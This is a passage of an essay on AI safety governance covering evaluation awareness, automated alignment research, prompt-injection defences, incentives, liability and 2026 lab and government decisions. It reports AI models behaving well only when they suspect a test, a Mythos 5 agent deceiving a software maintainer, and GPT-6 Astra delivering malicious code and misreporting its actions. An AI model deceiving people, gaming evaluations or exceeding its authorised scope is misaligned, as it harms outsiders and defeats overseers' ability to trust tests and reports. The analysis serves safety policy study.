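The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review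 was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

If risk is low because models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless other protections improve too. Alignment tests are a weak substitute for limited capability. As AISI points out, testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is much harder than testing what it can do. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can get the same test results as one that always behaves well.

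According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. The company measured this by examining the model's internal activity rather than relying on what the model wrote. But cheema complains that it gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

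### Could AI do the missing research?

Perhaps AI can work out how to align models where people haven't. Developers already delegate a good deal of research to it. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* posts (2026) estimate that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

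These figures cover AI research in general. The same agents can speed up work on more capable models, so faster research makes AI safer only if it helps alignment research enough. Nathan Calvin counts the 26% figure against Anthropic in a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduces.

Outside evaluators have been more cautious. METR (2026) judged in June that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On one open-ended research task, the model focused on poorly chosen measures of success, which is a relevant weakness in a system meant to study badly chosen objectives. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that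 the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

If agents become good enough to propose a training method for keeping a future model honest, people would still have to decide whether to believe it would work. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating research is easier than producing it. This is true of some alignment work. Researchers can try a jailbreak that an agent reports, and they can test an agent's ability to detect backdoors by planting some in a model and counting how many it finds.

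Other results are much harder to check. An experiment can show that a training method works on today's models in today's tests, but we need to know whether it will work on a more capable model that thinks nobody is watching. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), separates empirical work, which has relatively familiar standards of evidence, from conceptual work, where experts often disagree about what counts as a good argument. He hopes that automating empirical work first would help people learn to evaluate conceptual work.

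Checking is also harder when agents produce more results than people can review. If agents produce 1,000 results and reviewers find no mistakes in a random 20, as many as 14% of the results could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. This assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they read. Developers could use other models as reviewers and insert deliberate errors to measure how many the models catch. This would give a fair estimate for mistakes similar to the inserted ones.

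Training on reviewers' approval could also recreate the scanner problem. Approval would be the score, and an agent could raise it by doing sound research or just by writing convincing papers, even without any plan to deceive. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a related worry about current models. Companies publish alignment benchmark results, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

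Outsiders often can't examine the evidence that does exist. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it.

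## Incentives, responsibility and law

A security fix protects people only once someone adopts it, which may cost money or make a product less useful. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, hoped good engineering could avoid much of this difficulty. He coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*.

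Weinberg (1966), in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that a social problem exists because many people each behave in a harmful way. Solving it means persuading all of them to give up something now for a shared benefit later. Solving a technological problem takes far fewer decisions. Weinberg cited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who thought that building safer cars would reduce road deaths faster than teaching everyone to drive carefully. Weinberg also compared the contraceptive pill, which requires a decision every day, with the intrauterine device, which requires only one and so depends much less on people staying motivated. Browsers that update automatically have the same advantage over browsers that ask users first.

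Weinberg wrote that technological fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and that they need social action to take effect. He thought technology would "never replace social engineering" but could buy time and make hard problems easier.

Later critics accused Weinberg of defining problems too narrowly. *The Technological Fix as Social Cure-All* (Johnston, 2018) describes several versions of this objection. I think the strongest is that whoever offers the fix usually gets to define the problem. Weinberg considered cigarette filters obviously better than laws or health campaigns. Filters reduce the tar that a testing machine collects, but many smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply, and smoking continued to kill people. An AI company that measures safety by how its product treats customers could similarly overlook outsiders, such as the software maintainer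 whom a Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive.

ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* summarises Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson's account of when such fixes work, which compares vaccines with reading lessons. A vaccine contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, so it works even in a badly run health system. Its benefits are hard to dispute, and researchers can keep improving a standard product. No method of teaching children to read has these advantages. A parameterised query is much like a vaccine. Training a model to resist prompt injection falls between vaccines and reading lessons, because its success rate is measurable but depends heavily on who is attacking.

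### Why SQL injection lasted so long

A good fix was not enough to end SQL injection quickly. Parameterised queries stop it for any input, as an earlier section explained, and take a programmer little extra work. According to David C, the attacks were first described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, by which time SQL was a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

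Part of the reason for the delay seems to be that every programmer had to use the fix in every query. In PHP, a language behind many websites, the original functions for MySQL databases didn't support parameterised queries. In 2004 the PHP project added functions that did, but it kept the old ones until 2015. Programmers increasingly built sites with web frameworks, ready-made code that wrote safe queries automatically.

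A technical fix ended most of the problem, but only after people who controlled the tools had made it the default, and customers' data leaked in the meantime.

David C fears the same pattern with prompt injection, because companies are adding generative AI to most applications. Developers also have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt, which makes the problem harder. But a few companies build most of the leading models and agents, so far fewer people have to change what they do. Measures that limit the damage, such as giving an agent fewer tools, are also available now. Gekker and colleagues warn, however, that even where fixes exist, cost, distribution and the work of integrating them can delay or prevent their use.

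### Who pays when security fails

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study), argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as missing technology does.

Anderson's best example was fraud at cash machines. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A comparison of four countries can't rule out other explanations, but technology is an unlikely one, since all the banks could buy the same technology. In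 *The Threat*, a later interview, Anderson summarized the principle by saying that things break when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure".

Competition adds to the problem. Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, so the first product to become popular may take most of the market. Anderson described the resulting philosophy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and called it perfectly rational. He explained weak access controls in a similar way, since operating system vendors want to attract developers and strict controls make developers' work harder. Most applications for Windows NT therefore ran with an administrator's privileges or needed dangerously powerful services switched on. Agents with access to every tool for every task are a recent equivalent. For the same commercial reason, Anderson also doubted that vendors would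 soon offer a trusted computing base small enough to check thoroughly.

Buyers could correct this by paying more for secure products, but they often can't tell which ones are secure. Anderson illustrated the problem with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A market has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car accepts that, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000.

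The market for AI agents has a similar problem. If one vendor advertises its results against fixed attacks and a more careful vendor reports results against adaptive ones, the careful vendor's product will look worse.

Independent evaluation should help, but only if the evaluator has no reason to please the vendor. The US government once tested the products it planned to use. Under the later Common Criteria scheme, vendors paid commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, so vendors had a reason to look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the scheme and found none satisfactory.

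### A firm with two possible agents

A company is choosing which of two email agents to sell. The restricted one asks for approval before sending anything to a new address and can't open most links. It would earn $10 million a year, and attacks on it would cause $1 million in losses on average. The unrestricted one is more useful, so it would earn $13 million, but attacks would cause $8 million in losses. The company's preference depends on how much of those losses it has to pay.

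| Share of losses the company pays | Profit from restricted agent ($ million) | Profit from unrestricted agent ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 5.0 |

The company switches to the restricted agent when its share passes 3/7, or about 43%. Below that, it sells the riskier product even though its security staff know how to make a safer one.

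The totals in the last row include all the losses but leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay. On those totals, the restricted agent appears better for everyone taken together. If the unrestricted agent's extra features were worth another $5 million to customers, however, its total would be $10 million and it would be the better choice. An engineer can estimate how often attacks will succeed, but someone also has to decide whether one group's convenience justifies another group's losses.

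Better technology can change the company's choice without any new law. If improved planning let the restricted agent do more and earn $12.5 million, the company would prefer it even when paying only 10% of losses ($12.4 million against $12.2 million). Better training might instead cut the unrestricted agent's losses to $3 million. On the original figures, that agent would then be the better choice even if the company paid for all losses.

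Real safeguards vary a lot in how much computing they require. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. Anthropic's classifiers once added more than that and now add about 1%. A company can easily accept a 1% overhead, but 20% puts it at a real disadvantage if a competitor doesn't use such safeguards.

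### Decisions in 2026

OpenAI planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It would have handled more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). In late September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

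Without those tests, OpenAI might have released the model and learned about the problem from customers. But the tests couldn't establish how much worse a more capable model may be before it is unfit to sell. A rule against getting worse is also adequate only if the previous model was good enough, and GPT-6 Astra had tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of the simulated exercises described earlier. OpenAI chose the standard and decided that the model had failed it, but another company with the same results could have released the model.

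OpenAI would like such decisions to rest on more formal arguments. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any company continues a leading-edge reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success. The documentation would follow the safety case used in other safety-critical industries, a structured argument backed by evidence. OpenAI calls it an aspiration and concedes that an AI safety case is hard to make as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power. Even with a rigorous safety case, someone would have to decide how much risk to accept.

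Anthropic's decision came earlier in a model's life. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that the company had postponed training its next model. Dario Amodei says the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment before training started. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

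The company's engineers could judge which protections were unfinished. METR's review attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, which was another reason to improve protections before training a stronger model. Neither point shows why the right delay was six weeks rather than six months. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Competition evidently affected how he judged the drawbacks of delay, although a competitor's progress doesn't affect how secure Anthropic's weights are.

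Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down, but may lose customers if it slows down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not one-off decisions by companies. Technology can't settle what pace to agree on, but it could help verify that companies keep to it, for example by giving outsiders reliable records of how much computing a company has used.

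In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic over other companies, it asks them to tell those companies which of its responsible practices attracted them. Amodei says the companies then become much more interested in those practices, but he has a stake in this account and gives no figures for the effect. He also doesn't think competition is enough, and he proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and would limit the speed of AI development.

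The US government has chosen a looser arrangement, which Lawfare described in October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. During the pre-release period, officials can test whether a model writes working exploits. They then have to weigh how criminals would use that ability against how defenders would, and decide who should get the model first.

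On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a second agreement, a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Voluntary audits may reveal problems, but they do not change the share of losses in the table.

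The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that employers use to screen job applicants, such as the CV scorer in earlier sections. These systems must withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses, and the Act specifically mentions poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment postponed the duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for systems such as the CV scorer, and by a year, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products.

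The delay had a technical reason. The detailed standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, and a company can't easily show that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out. Lawmakers still had to decide who should carry the risk in the meantime. They could have kept high-risk systems off the market until the standards existed, but they let companies keep selling them, so for now job applicants bear more of the risk.

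### The case against relying on rules

These examples also support a sceptical view of law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who wants legislation, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The EU's high-risk duties will start to apply more than three years after the Act became law, and by then developers will have replaced their models many times. A rule that names a particular defence might force companies to keep using it after attackers have learned to beat it.

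Institutions can also make security worse. Anderson thought that certifying a product under the Common Criteria could harm the customer. If someone fighting a forged digital signature asked for the product's documentation, a court might refuse to order its release because the product was certified. He expected businesses and governments to create two new bad incentives for each one that regulators removed.

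A cheap fix that is on by default can avoid much of this. Suppose a law requires a safeguard that stops every attack of a certain kind, and half of companies obey it. If attacks are spread evenly, the law prevents 50% of them. A safeguard that stops only 80% of attacks, but is on by default and stays on for 95% of users, prevents 76%. It might also arrive years earlier. The history of SQL injection fits this argument, since David C credits better defaults with the improvement and doesn't mention any law. The share of Android's bugs that involve memory safety has also fallen, mostly because of a company's choice of programming language.

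I find this convincing for safeguards that have few drawbacks. Rust, for example, prevents memory bugs without making programs slow. The argument is less convincing when the safe setting makes the product noticeably less useful, as it did for many of the agents in the tests of information-flow control. The vendor then has the same reason to leave the setting off as the company in the table. SQL injection also became rare only after years of leaks, and earlier pressure on toolmakers might have shortened that period.

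### How liability and standards create demand

Rules can create demand for technical fixes. If the company in the table had to pay half the losses, it would gain from any invention that made the restricted agent more useful, and other firms could sell it such inventions.

Something similar is happening in banking. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, interviews Mick McNeil, whose London startup sells banks and other regulated companies a system for controlling AI agents. McNeil says no vendor can promise to catch every injection, so his company designed the system on the assumption that one will get through. It limits each agent to approved tools and data, can require a named person to approve important steps, and keeps an audit trail that shows any tampering. McNeil is promoting his own product and wouldn't discuss what had triggered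 a stop in practice. Still, a bank that has to answer for its agent's mistakes has an obvious reason to buy the kind of restrictions security researchers recommend.

Liability works best when it falls on someone who can prevent the harm cheaply. Anderson discusses attacks that flood a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked home computers. People might pay $100 for software that protects their own machine, but hardly anyone would pay $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon. The economist Hal Varian proposed making network operators pay for the damage, since they could put pressure on their customers or supply the software themselves. The business that deploys an AI agent often chooses its permissions, while the model's developer controls how well it resists injections, so a court might reasonably divide the loss between them. Making volunteers pay for flaws in free software would be a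 mistake, because most of them couldn't afford it and might stop writing it.

Standards create demand because buyers can use them to decide what to ask for. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices match California's law on AI transparency and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. Common measurements could ease the used-car problem if they include adaptive attacks and vendors don't choose their own examiners. Governments can also create demand as customers. If the US government added a reference monitor to its standard security baseline for agents that handle sensitive data, vendors would have a reason to build one.

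Some protection is too expensive for any single company to justify. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in such measures, because AI companies face state attacks that none of them can handle alone. The leaders and experts they consulted ranked a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage as the top priority, ahead of every technical project.

Liability also fails when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 million on a safeguard that removed the risk. For harms on that scale, a government has to require safeguards in advance, which means deciding how much risk of disaster it will accept.
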